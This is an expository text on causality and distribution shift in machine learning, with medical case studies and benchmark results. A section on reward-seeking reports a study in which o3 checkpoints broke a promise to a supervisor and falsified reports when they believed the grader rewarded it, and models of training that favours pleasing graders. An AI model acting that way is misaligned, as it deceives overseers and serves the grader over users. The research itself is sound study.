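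Proxies can also fail. At a hospital where doctors prescribe lower doses for the same severity, the third rule would predict scores that are too high. Reddy and colleagues accept that no finite set of proxies can fully make up for an unrecorded confounder.

They also trained models on eight of Nastl and Hardt's tasks. The table gives the average out-of-distribution accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Causal features | Arguably causal features | All features |
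|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (an ensemble of decision trees) | 69.9 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
| Neural network | 69.7 | 73.8 | 73.3 |
| Group DRO | 69.6 | 73.5 | 72.3 |
| IRM | 61.2 | 63.0 | 64.9 |
| Risk extrapolation | 56.6 | 63.5 | 63.1 |

For XGBoost, adding the arguably causal features produced 6.8 of the 7.1 points gained, and adding the rest produced 0.3. For three of the other methods, adding the rest reduced accuracy slightly. These averages are therefore strong evidence against using only the features that are certain to be causes, but weak evidence for adding features that are clearly not causes. The averages come from random settings, which may be unfair to methods that need careful tuning.

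The evidence that hidden confounding is behind these results is less solid. Reddy and colleagues estimate how much the environment, E, reveals about the outcome once the inputs are known, written I(Y; E | X). For seven of the eight tasks their estimates are between 1.88 and 2.13. These cannot be right, because a yes-or-no outcome contains at most one bit of information. The estimates also conflict with an identity that holds for any data:

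I(X; E) + I(Y; E | X) = I(Y; E) + I(X; E | Y)

For food stamps, the other three estimates imply a value of 0.03 + 0.126 − 0.108 = 0.048, not the 2.118 in the paper. The implied values are still above zero for all eight tasks, so P(Y|X) probably differs between environments. But a hidden confounder is only one possible reason. Another is that two states may have different eligibility rules, in which case the mechanism that determines who receives food stamps differs between them.

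### Were the causal features really causal?

In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) object that Nastl and Hardt's study did not test causal features fairly. They re-examined three tasks where causal models had done especially badly, which were predicting income, public health coverage and voting. Many features labelled causal or arguably causal in the study showed the largest concept shifts, while many of the others barely shifted. Place of birth and race shifted a lot in the income data, as did age in the health coverage data. Machlanski and colleagues argue that if causal mechanisms stay the same, either the labels are wrong or hidden confounders are interfering. In either case, the model with all features performed better because it included the stable ones.

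A cause's link with the outcome can also change because another cause has become more common, as in the example of the drug and the gene. This can happen even when every label is correct and there is no hidden confounder.

Machlanski and colleagues are right that these results do not refute the theory, and Nastl and Hardt say so too. The theory concerns models that have all the outcome's parents as inputs, and four facts about a person are not all the causes of diabetes. The objection is less help to an engineer who wants to use the theory, because that engineer also has an incomplete table and has to decide from published research which columns are causes. If careful researchers following that procedure mostly picked unstable features, the procedure is unsafe, regardless of what a complete list of causes would have achieved.

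### Were the shifts severe enough?

A second objection is that most benchmarks do not contain the kind of shift that would harm a model relying on spurious correlations. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue this in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* They derive conditions under which a shift would expose that reliance, and show that accuracy on the line, a strong correlation between models' in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy, disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading benchmarks they checked still show accuracy on the line. Good results for ordinary training on such a benchmark are therefore weak evidence of how a model will perform when a correlation no longer holds.

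*OoD-Bench* (2022) draws a related distinction between diversity shift, where the new environment contains things that were absent from training, and correlation shift, where a feature's link with the label changes, as colour's does in Colored MNIST. Recognising the sketches in PACS after training on the other three styles is largely a diversity shift. The unfamiliar style makes the task harder, but it doesn't necessarily make a helpful feature misleading.

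This criticism is a good reason not to use the benchmarks to judge whether a method can ignore unstable features, but it does not show that engineers should expect worse shifts in practice. Many of the benchmarks use data from real hospitals, cameras and surveys, and if useful correlations hold across those changes, that is evidence for using the correlations. Keeping only the datasets where ordinary training fails would make ordinary training look worse than it is. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues make the better suggestion of looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change how a system works and were not chosen to make a particular method look good.

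Averages can also hide correlations that no longer hold. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues developed a procedure called OODSelect to look for them. They trained hundreds or thousands of models for each dataset and recorded which test cases each model got right. They then used an optimiser to search the out-of-distribution cases for a subset of a given size on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy tended to do worse.

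On the full set of 71,433 chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the two accuracies had the usual positive correlation, at 0.86. On a subset of 55,000 of those images (77%), the correlation was −0.60. The largest subsets with a clearly negative correlation made up about half of a set of online comments and a quarter of a set of wildlife photographs, but only 6% of the sketches in PACS.

An optimiser that searches for negative correlations might find them by chance, so Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues ran several checks. They measured the correlations on models they had not used to select the subsets, and the X-ray result held even when those models had different architectures. Random subsets kept the positive correlation. The cases that models most often got wrong gave a correlation near zero, so the selected subsets are not just hard cases. In the X-rays, models with better overall scores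 did worse on patients with certain conditions of the lung lining. For the tissue slides, nobody can say what the selected images have in common.

These checks make it likely that the pattern is real, but a correlation does not measure how much harm a model does. For example, two hypothetical models at a new hospital might perform differently on a subset containing 77% of patients. Model A is right for 70% of the subset and 90% of the other patients, while Model B is right for 72% and 60%. B is more accurate on the subset, but A is more accurate overall, at 74.6% against 69.2%. Someone choosing by the average would pick A, giving up two percentage points on the subset to gain thirty on the rest. Whether that is acceptable depends on who is in the subset and what a wrong diagnosis would mean for them, so the average alone cannot justify the choice.

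### Causal structure as a guide

Recent work uses causal knowledge to suggest useful features rather than to exclude the rest. *CAFE* (Malarkkan, Ying and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that builds new features by combining columns, for instance by multiplying or dividing them. The system first estimates a causal graph and sorts the columns into direct causes, indirect causes and others. It then favours combinations that involve causes but can still use any column.

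The researchers tested CAFE on US census data, moving from California to Texas, from California to Ohio, and from 2014 to 2018. It kept between 91.4% and 95.2% of its in-distribution performance. A rival system that builds features without causal guidance did worse than the original columns in two of the three shifts. The two systems also differ in other ways, so the causal graph may not explain the whole gap. Still, the rival's results show that adding a feature built to fit the training data can be worse than adding none. The advice to use every predictive feature is therefore safer for recorded columns than for features a computer derives from them.

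Causal theory can also identify which columns a model needs when conditions do not change. The Markov boundary of an outcome consists of its causes, its effects and the other causes of those effects. Under standard assumptions, no other column adds information once a model has these. In the toxin example, the boundary of severity includes both the exposure and the blood marker, so the ideal set for prediction includes more than causes.

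Wan, Gorantla and colleagues (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary*, measured the benefit on 3,450 artificial tasks with 40 to 1,000 features and 1,000 cases each. With only the true boundary as input, the median error fell by 35% for ridge regression, a linear method, but only by 4% for XGBoost, which already ignores many useless columns. Part of the benefit is that there are fewer coefficients to estimate. In ordinary linear regression with p features, n cases and noise variance σ², estimating the coefficients adds an expected error of

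σ² × p / (n − p − 1).

With 1,000 cases, this is 0.25σ² for 200 features and 0.02σ² for 20.

In practice an engineer has to estimate the boundary, and the advantage mostly disappeared when the boundary was estimated. At 200 features, the best of three algorithms improved ridge regression on 98.9% of tasks, but it improved TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on millions of artificial tables, on only 37.4%. Leaving out a needed feature did more damage than adding a redundant one, because the error from a redundant feature shrinks as data accumulate, whereas more data cannot remove the error from a missing one. This favours keeping a feature when its role is unclear. But the training and test data in these tasks came from the same distribution, so a redundant feature could not become misleading, as it can after a shift.

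### How often and how strongly correlations change

The disagreement depends on how often, and how strongly, real shifts weaken or reverse the correlations that models use. A simplified version of a simulation by Machlanski and colleagues shows the trade-off. Let Y = X + sR + noise, where X is a cause, R is a non-causal feature, and X, R and the noise are independent with variance 1. In training s is 1, so a model with both features learns to predict X + R. In a new environment, where s may differ, its mean squared error is 1 + (1 − s)², while a model that uses only X has an error of 1 + s².

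| Strength of R's link in the new environment (s) | Error with both features | Error with the cause only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0 (gone) | 2 | 1 |
| −1 (reversed) | 5 | 2 |

The extra feature does harm once the correlation loses more than half of its strength, even without reversing. After smaller changes, the model with both features still performs better, which fits what Nastl and Hardt found, since their causal models started so far behind.

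The better choice also depends on how often the link reverses. If it reverses in a fraction p of new environments and stays the same in the others, the average error is 1 + 4p with both features and 2 with the cause only. Using both is therefore better on average if the link reverses in fewer than a quarter of environments. An engineer who installs one model in one hospital may still prefer a constant error of 2 to a small chance of an error of 5.

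The 16 tasks put only a loose limit on that fraction. The causal features did not do better in any of them, but even if the tasks were a random sample of the situations in which people use models, that result would be compatible with causal features doing better in up to about 17% of those situations. The tasks are not a random sample, because researchers can only use environments for which somebody has already collected outcomes, which excludes, for example, a change of policy that has just come into force. Nastl and Hardt themselves name two medical problems where causal methods may prove useful: predicting deaths from pneumonia outside hospital and predicting hospital deaths after a change of records system.

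An engineer who has some outcomes from the new environment can use them to choose which features to include. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, describe a skin-cancer model that will be used on a population with different skin tones. One group of symptoms will look different there, and nobody knows whether another will. Causal knowledge narrows the choice to two models, one that uses only the causes and one that also uses the second group of symptoms. If those symptoms have not shifted, leaving them out would discard useful information.

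For linear models, Kostin and colleagues prove that the number of labelled cases needed to choose reliably between the candidates grows in proportion to 1/Δ, where Δ is the difference between their errors in the new environment. The proof assumes plenty of data from the old environment and a limited change in the inputs. With too few labelled cases, no algorithm can reliably make use of the better candidate. Large shifts tend to produce large differences, so causal knowledge helps most when conditions have changed a lot. After a small shift, the candidates may be too close to tell apart, but choosing the wrong one then adds little error.

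## The view that broad training supplies the missing structure

Most of the models in the previous sections learned from a single table of records or collection of pictures. Large language models learn from books, scientific papers, computer code and conversations, and some researchers argue that such varied data contain the causal information that any single dataset lacks. For example, one hospital's records may not show whether a substance in the blood causes a disease or results from it, but a model also trained on reports of the relevant experiments may have learned the answer from them.

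Pearl holds that systems trained to predict passively observed data can learn only associations, which makes it doubtful that broad training could supply the missing structure. Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025), in *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*, accept the theory of the causal hierarchy but reject the claim that such systems can learn only associations. They point out that a model can passively observe somebody else's intervention. In *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, Alice eats a cake without knowing whether it will make her grow or shrink, and then she grows. A model that learns to predict the next word of that story learns from an account of an action and its result.

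### How causal information gets into training data

Broad training supplies causal structure most directly through written accounts of experiments. The report of a drug trial gives the recovery rate among patients randomly assigned to receive the drug, so a language model can learn P(recovery | do(drug)) from the text as it would learn any other fact. The model still has to apply what it has learned. It might state the trial's result correctly when asked about the drug, yet rely on a correlation when predicting how a particular patient will do.

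Training data also include records of people and machines acting. In 2023, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues tested what a model can learn from these in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*. They trained an agent to imitate recordings of an expert that first experimented on a set of variables to find out which affected which, then used the results to pursue a goal. The agent never acted during training. When the researchers later let it act, it experimented in the same way, and found and used causal links that had never appeared in the recordings. It had learned a method for finding causes. This method helps only a system that can experiment when in use, which a model that predicts risks from a patient's file cannot do.

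A third source is data from many environments. In the earlier blood example, two causal models fitted the same records but required different predictions once a new diet made the level of the substance more variable. Records from before and after the diet can therefore show the direction of causation, provided the diet acts only on the substance.

Engineers can also invent causal models, generate data from them and train a network on that data. The data can include as many interventions as the engineers like, but they have to decide in advance what the causal models look like.

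### Variety and quantity

Large corpora are usually also varied, so it is easy to credit size with what variety has done. A condition called positivity separates the two. Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell (2026), in *Causal Foundation Models*, write it as

P(T = t | X = x) > 0 for every treatment t and every kind of patient x.

Suppose a hospital gives a drug to all its severe cases and none of its mild ones. Ten million of its records contain no more information about the drug's effect on mild cases than ten thousand do. A few hundred records from a hospital that gives the drug to some of its mild cases would be more useful for estimating that effect than all ten million.

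The quantity of data still matters even when the data are varied. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) concerns transformers, the type of network behind large language models, trained to forecast series of measurements. The researchers recovered causal links from these networks more accurately as the data grew larger and more varied. Traditional algorithms for discovering causes did not improve in this way.

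Training on data from varied sources can mislead a model that cannot tell the sources apart, as when the line fitted to two hospitals' pooled drug doses sloped the wrong way. Unlike a spreadsheet with the hospital column deleted, web text often contains clues to where a passage came from, which may help a language model avoid some of these reversals.

No corpus contains every combination of circumstances. Twenty yes-or-no background features have more than a million combinations, and forty have more than a trillion. A model could generalise from far fewer if it learned the effect of each feature separately and then combined them. But this works only if the features act separately, which is an assumption about the causal structure that needs to be justified.

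### Counterfactual answers from a next-token predictor

The clearest evidence that prediction can produce causal reasoning comes from Butkus and Kriegeskorte's experiment. They built every causal model of a simple type with four variables. Each variable is the sum of a constant, some noise and the earlier variables, with each earlier variable multiplied by −1, 0 or 1. A multiplier of 0 means there is no arrow between the two variables. The constants are also −1, 0 or 1, so four constants and six possible arrows give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 models.

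The researchers then generated text about these causal models in an invented language. Each data string named a causal model by an arbitrary four-letter code, set at most two of its four variables, and listed noisy values for all four. Each inference string contained a counterfactual question about a causal model and the correct answer. A transformer learned to predict the next symbol in both kinds of string, but for 1,000 of the causal models it saw only data strings.

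Counterfactual questions belong to the layer that Pearl calls imagining. Suppose the second variable equals the first plus noise, and their observed values are 1.0 for the first and 1.3 for the second. The noise was 0.3, so if the first variable had been 3.0, the second would have been 3.3. To answer such a question about one of the 1,000 causal models, the transformer had to work out that model's causal arrows from data strings and combine them with a method of inference that it had seen only in strings about other models.

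The trained model's predicted averages for the 1,000 causal models were off by 0.016, compared with 2.237 for a constant guess. The error was 0.017 for the causal models with worked answers in training.

Butkus and Kriegeskorte also looked inside the network. Halfway through its twelve layers, a linear decoder could read one of the ten coefficients without error and the others with 45–77% accuracy, where guessing would give 33%. In one example, they altered the network's internal activity so that the decoder read an arrow where there had been none, and the network's answers changed to match the altered causal model. The theorems of Richens and Everitt provide no evidence that an agent uses its causal model internally.

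The experiment disproves the claim that training on prediction can never lead to causal reasoning, but its conditions were favourable. The data strings labelled every intervention, and over all of training the network saw about 3,000 of them for each causal model. There were no hidden confounders. Arrows always ran from lower-numbered variables to higher-numbered ones, so the network never had to work out which of two variables affected the other, which is the question the blood example leaves open. The network also had worked answers for the other 58,049 causal models, all of the same simple type. *Counterfactual reasoning* (2025) reports preliminary signs of a related ability in small language models, but those models had not learned from natural language either. Neither experiment tests whether ordinary text contains enough clearly described interventions to teach a model about, say, sepsis.

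### Training on invented causal models

Causal foundation models apply this approach to practical problems. Engineers generate many artificial causal models and use each one to produce a dataset and the true effect of a treatment. A network learns to predict the effect from the dataset. Given a new dataset, such as a hospital's records, it then estimates the treatment's effect in one pass, without further training. Conventionally, an analyst proposes a causal mechanism, chooses a statistical method to fit it, and starts again for each new problem. Stith and colleagues report that the new models are much faster than conventional methods and perform better.

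Such a network learns to approximate Bayesian inference, with the collection of artificial causal models as its prior. In the blood example, suppose that the substance causes the disease in half of the artificial models and results from it in the other half. Both kinds of model fit the records equally well, so the odds stay even however many patients the hospital adds. Setting the level of the substance to 2 gives an expected severity of 1.6 if the substance causes the disease and 0 if it results from it, so the network's best single estimate is 0.8, which is wrong in either case. If the engineers had generated only models where the substance causes the disease, the network would answer 1.6 with great confidence, even at a hospital where the correct answer is 0.

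The causal assumptions are therefore built into the program that generates the training data instead of being stated in the analyst's diagram, as Stith and colleagues acknowledge. The usual setting requires ignorability, which means that among patients with the same recorded characteristics, the choice of treatment is unrelated to how they would have fared with or without it. Doctors break this assumption when they notice that a patient looks frail and don't write it down. Stith and colleagues say that the assumption cannot be tested in practice. A network that reported both possible answers in the blood example, instead of their average, would at least warn its user that the records don't determine which answer is correct.

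### Accurate predictions without the mechanism

A model can also learn from plenty of varied data and still miss the mechanism that produced them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on planetary orbits simulated using Newton's law of gravitation, F = Gm₁m₂/r², and it learned to predict the orbits very accurately. To test whether it had learned anything like this law, they trained it a little further to predict the forces on the planets. The formula that best described its predicted forces was wrong and changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

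The likely explanation is that the network could predict orbits without the law. Somebody who has seen part of an ellipse can continue it without knowing about forces, as Kepler did before Newton. The network was small by current standards and trained only on orbits, so the result is weak evidence about what a general model of 2026 has learned about physics. It does show that a model can predict orbits almost perfectly across many solar systems without having a usable version of the law.

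Current general models have considerable but uneven causal skill. Leban, Saarinen and Sun (2026), in *CausalDS*, tested twelve of them as data analysts. Each task came with a story about an invented situation, and usually a table of data that the model could analyse by writing code. Some questions could not be answered from the data, and the right response was to decline to answer.

Every model recovered the causal graph from the story almost without error, but the stories describe the causal links in words, so the task is closer to reading than to discovery. The models differed much more in judging what the data could establish. In one story, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, but they do so only if the subsidy is large enough and the subsoil is permeable. Permeability, which nobody recorded, also affects erosion. The subsidy is an instrument: comparing farmers with large and small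 subsidies gives information about the effect of irrigation on erosion in permeable fields. But nobody irrigates the impermeable fields, so without further assumptions the data cannot determine the average effect over all fields. The models' most common reasoning error was drawing stronger conclusions than the graph allows, usually in problems with an instrument.

The table gives results for five of the models on the harder of two exams, which each model took three times. The middle columns cover 97 questions whose answers could be marked right or wrong, including those the model should have declined to answer.

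| Model | Right at least once in three runs | Right in all three runs | Median relative error of numerical answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 94.8% | 86.6% | 0.155 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 92.8% | 81.4% | 0.140 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 90.7% | 81.4% | 0.125 |
| GLM 5.3 | 89.7% | 68.0% | 0.121 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 75.3% | 32.0% | 1.022 |

The top four models' ranking on right-or-wrong questions is the reverse of their ranking on numerical accuracy. Some models were also inconsistent. GLM 5.3, for example, got 89.7% of the questions right at least once but only 68.0% right every time, so a single run could overstate its reliability. Leban and colleagues also found that models which answered nearly all the answerable questions correctly declined only about half of the unanswerable ones. The models' 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect less than 95% of the time. In three quarters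 of the misses, the estimate was sound but the interval was too narrow.

These weaknesses may not last. GPT-6 Astra got 86.6% of the 97 questions right in all three runs, while GPT-5.5, an older model from the same company, got only 63.9%. But even a perfect analyst could only decline to answer the unanswerable questions. Broad training can teach a model to recognise that a hospital's records are not enough to answer a question, but it cannot supply the missing fact about that hospital unless the training data contain it.

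### When the goal itself is ambiguous

In all these cases, it was unclear what the model had learned about the world. Training can leave a model's goal equally unclear. In reinforcement learning, a model tries different actions, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. In a well-known example from 2022, researchers trained an agent to play the video game CoinRun, rewarding it for collecting a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it.

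The coin and the right-hand end of the level appear together in training, as the cow and the grass do, and the remedy is the same. If some training levels have the coin elsewhere, running to the right earns less than going for the coin. Training a language model creates an ambiguity that is harder to remove. The model's answers are scored by a grader, which is a program or another model. The grader usually rewards what the user wants, so a model that tries to serve the user earns the same reward as one that aims for a high score from the grader. The next table compares the two situations, assuming that the model can tell what the grader will reward.

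| Training case | Reward for the intended behaviour | Reward for the unintended rule |
|---|---|---|
| Coin at the right-hand end | 1 | 1 |
| Coin elsewhere | 1 | 0 |
| Grader rewards what the user wants | 1 | 1 |
| Grader rewards something else | 0 | 1 |

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, doubt that adding more varied tasks, the standard remedy for such ambiguities, will work when a model could be either serving the user or pleasing the grader. Moving the coin gives the intended behaviour an advantage, but no new task can give serving the user that advantage, because the reward for the new task also comes from a grader. When the grader makes a mistake, training favours pleasing the grader.

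They also found a way to measure the difference. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. To change that belief, they trained two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers some feature f and another party prefers the opposite. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are the other way round. The measure is

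(rate of f when the grader prefers it) − (rate of f when the other party prefers it).

The documents have to mention both the grader and the users. If a model learned only that the grader likes a certain coding style and then adopted it, it might have done so because it concluded that users like that style too.

The researchers applied the test to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but cannot finish its work without it. When the documents stated that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, the latest version broke its promise 87% of the time. With the two preferences swapped, it did so 9% of the time. The earliest version broke its promise 40% and 24% of the time, respectively, so the gap grew from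 16 to 78 percentage points during training. The results were similar on a task that gives the model a reason to falsify a report.

Højmark and colleagues also tested preferences with no moral content, such as whether code should use single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 tasks, the models' tendency to side with the grader grew during training, whether the other party was the user, the company's leadership or an invented EU law. When the documents set two of the other parties against each other, the models' tendency to side with one over the other changed much less, so it is unlikely that later versions had merely become more responsive to documents of any kind.

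The researchers checked their measure on three models they had trained to please a known party. It usually identified that party, but on three of four tasks a model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader. The growth in o3 was also much clearer on some coding tasks than on others. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applies the same test to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this type of training, and finds no such effect. Reinforcement learning therefore does not always produce a reward-seeker, and nobody has established which difference between the two training runs explains the contrast.

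### What varied training selects

Variety in training might be one of the differences that matter. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests that training may favour widely applicable habits of thought because it reinforces them in more circumstances. The post *Physics of RL* turns this idea into a toy model, in which a system can approach each task by reasoning about the grader or by using a skill specific to that task.

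A simplified version shows why variety could matter. Suppose that reasoning about the grader is rare at first but gives better results than the untrained skills do. This habit carries over fully between environments and would take over after 100,000 attempts in any mix of them. Each environment also has its own skill, which catches up with the habit after 1,000 attempts there and is no use elsewhere. If 200,000 attempts are spread evenly over 10 environments, all the skills catch up after 10,000 attempts, and the habit loses its advantage long before it can take over. If the same 200,000 attempts are spread evenly over 200 environments, the skills need all of them to catch up, so the habit takes over first.

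In *Physics of RL*, the rarer a habit is initially, the more environments it needs before it wins, and the relationship is roughly linear on logarithmic scales. The result depends on reward-seeking having an advantage on average and carrying over at least as well as the specific skills. The post calls several of its assumptions unrealistic, including that practising a task without thinking about the grader does not improve the model's performance when it does think about the grader. One reader objected that if reward-seeking depends on the specific skills, training may simply improve those skills.

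Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures in training make a trait more common. Such measurements could help show whether variety favours reward-seeking, as the toy model suggests.

Seeking reward works in many environments, but so does arithmetic, and so does finding out what the user wants and doing it. Variety alone therefore gives no reason to expect a model to please graders rather than users. The outcome also depends on the cases where the two conflict, and in those cases the grader determines the reward. Varied training selects for behaviour that stays rewarded across the training environments. This removes a dependence on details that vary, such as the position of a coin, but it may strengthen a dependence on the grader, which is present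 in every environment.

Choosing the added tasks carefully may still help. OpenAI added a small amount of data to a realistic reinforcement learning run to reward traits such as concern for human welfare under pressure or competing incentives. The model became more truthful and more open to correction, and it improved on dozens of separate evaluations, including tests of deception and of exploiting flaws in a grader. These gains are encouraging because they extended well beyond the added data. But a reward-seeker that recognised the evaluations as tests could improve in the same way. Running Højmark and colleagues' test on the model before and after the extra training would help show whether its goals had changed or only its beliefs about what graders reward.

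## Evidence from medicine

Medicine provides some of the best evidence on whether the relationships a model learns continue to hold. Patients, equipment and treatments differ between hospitals and change over time, and researchers can often work out afterwards why a model did worse in a new place. But in one of the best-known cases, the model would have become dangerous as soon as doctors acted on it, even if the patients and equipment had stayed the same.

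### When treatment makes an illness look harmless

In the mid-1990s, a large American project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that on one dataset, neural networks reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. (The AUC, or area under the curve, was also used in the watermark experiment. Here it is the chance that a model gives a random patient who died a higher risk than a random survivor.) But a less accurate method that produced readable rules had learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia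 patients.

As with the heart drug in the exercise population, the prediction was correct only while the treatment continued, so using it to decide who needed care was dangerous. A hospital that used it to choose outpatients would have sent asthmatic patients home, where their risk would have been much higher than average.

The researchers knew several ways to correct the asthma error, but they rejected the neural networks because they were worried about errors they had not found. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The researchers used logistic regression instead because, although it had learned the asthma pattern too, it gave asthma a single weight that anyone could read and change.

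Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more accurate model that people can still read, using the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, 10.9% of whom died. It has the form

log-odds of death = β₀ + the sum of fⱼ(xⱼ) over all inputs + the sum of fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ) over a few pairs of inputs

Each f is a curve or surface learned from the data. A doctor can see from the asthma graph that asthma lowers the predicted risk, and can set the graph to zero or redraw it. The model's AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.84 for logistic regression on the same records.

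Redrawing the graph requires knowledge that the records may not contain. If nearly all asthmatic patients went to intensive care, hardly any cases show how they would have fared at home. A test on held-out patients would probably favour the uncorrected model, because those patients received the same care. Deleting the asthma column before training might not work, since wheezing is another of the 46 inputs and could act as a proxy for asthma.

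Restricting the model's inputs to causes of survival would not have excluded asthma, because asthma does affect survival, partly by prompting doctors to provide intensive care. Searching for relationships that are invariant across hospitals would also have kept asthma if every hospital treated it this way. A causal diagram would have exposed the problem, but only if it included treatment. The path asthma → intensive care → survival shows that sending patients with asthma home removes the care that keeps their risk low.

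Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025), in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, re-analysed the pneumonia records from 78 hospitals in 1987 and 1988. After adjusting for the other recorded risk factors, they found that the odds of death were 20% lower for patients with a history of asthma, 18% lower for those with chronic lung disease and more than 30% lower for those with a history of chest pain. For a patient otherwise at the average risk of 10.9%, a 20% cut in the odds reduces the risk to 8.9%. These results did not depend on the type of model, so a more powerful model trained on the same records would probably have the same flaw.

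Lengerich and colleagues studied three datasets that together cover about three decades of intensive care at one hospital. In all three, patients with blood sodium above 155 milliequivalents per litre had a lower risk of death than patients at 145, the top of the healthy range. Doctors gave more water and electrolytes to patients above about 150, which probably explains the lower risk. An accurate model trained on these data would rank some of the patients who most need treatment as relatively safe.

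Some of the relationships also changed over the years. In the oldest dataset, the risk of death rose steeply with blood urea nitrogen, a waste product that the kidneys normally remove, but in the newer ones it rose much less. A model trained on the oldest data would therefore have overestimated the later risk. Creatinine, another waste product the kidneys remove, became more misleading. In the newest dataset, the risk peaked at moderately high creatinine levels and fell at very high ones, where doctors more often used a continuous form of dialysis.

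Lengerich and colleagues attribute these changes to better treatment. That is plausible, but the evidence is observational, so the changes could also reflect differences between the patients. For instance, people whose kidneys failed years ago may have very high creatinine and still be more stable than patients whose kidneys have just begun to fail.

### Recognising the hospital instead of the disease

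Like the clinical notes on drug abuse, medical images can reveal which hospital they came from. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) studied this with 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the images were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. A model trained on images from both Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two sources, but 0.815 on images from Indiana.

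Another network identified the source of more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the picture to mark left or right, but most parts of an image were enough on their own. Knowing the hospital is very useful for predicting pneumonia, because about 91% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the others came from the NIH. If we pair a random pneumonia image with a random image without pneumonia, the first is from Mount Sinai and the second from the NIH in about 73% of pairs. Both come from the same hospital in another 25%, where a guess is right half the time. Ranking images by hospital alone should give an AUC of about 0.73 + 0.125, or roughly 0.86, and Zech and colleagues measured 0.861.

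Much of the drop from 0.931 to 0.815 comes from an inflated starting score rather than a failure to transfer. The same network scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone, because recognising the hospital does not help to rank images from a single hospital. Its score in Indiana was no worse than either of these.

In a further experiment, Zech and colleagues tested the effect of prevalence directly. They drew several training sets, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from the NIH. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the split of those cases between the two hospitals varied.

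| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC on new images from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more unequal the rates were, the better the network did on images from the training hospitals and the worse it did in Indiana. An engineer choosing by the ordinary test score would therefore have picked the network that did worst in Indiana. The Indiana scores are imprecise, because only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, but they fall steadily as the rates become more unequal in either direction.

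A model trained and used at a single hospital can still have this problem. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). A network that relied on the difference between machines to predict pneumonia would become less accurate if the hospital swapped the machines between departments.

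Zech and colleagues also note that doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so a network might learn to detect the tube instead of the collapse. It would do well on past images from any hospital but could still be useless, because it could miss patients whose collapsed lung nobody had yet noticed.

### COVID-19 and newer image models

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers trained networks on X-rays of infected patients from one source and uninfected patients from another. Any difference between the sources then predicted infection perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee reproduced this design in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), using 408 images of infected patients from scientific publications and websites and about 112,000 images from the NIH. Their networks did very well on held-out images but lost half of their predictive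 performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. By editing the images, the researchers confirmed that the networks relied partly on left-right markers and the position of patients' shoulders.

DeGrave and colleagues considered other explanations for the drop. Simpler networks showed the same drop, so network size did not explain it. The drop also remained when they counted a Spanish patient as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in the image. Networks trained on the Spanish images, where both groups came from the same region, also did badly on the other dataset.

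Some shortcuts can still work at another hospital. The networks could tell a patient's sex from an X-ray even in the new dataset. If more men than women are infected in both places, a network could use sex to raise its score in both without detecting any sign of the disease. DeGrave and colleagues therefore warn that a good score at an outside hospital does not prove a network is using medically relevant signs.

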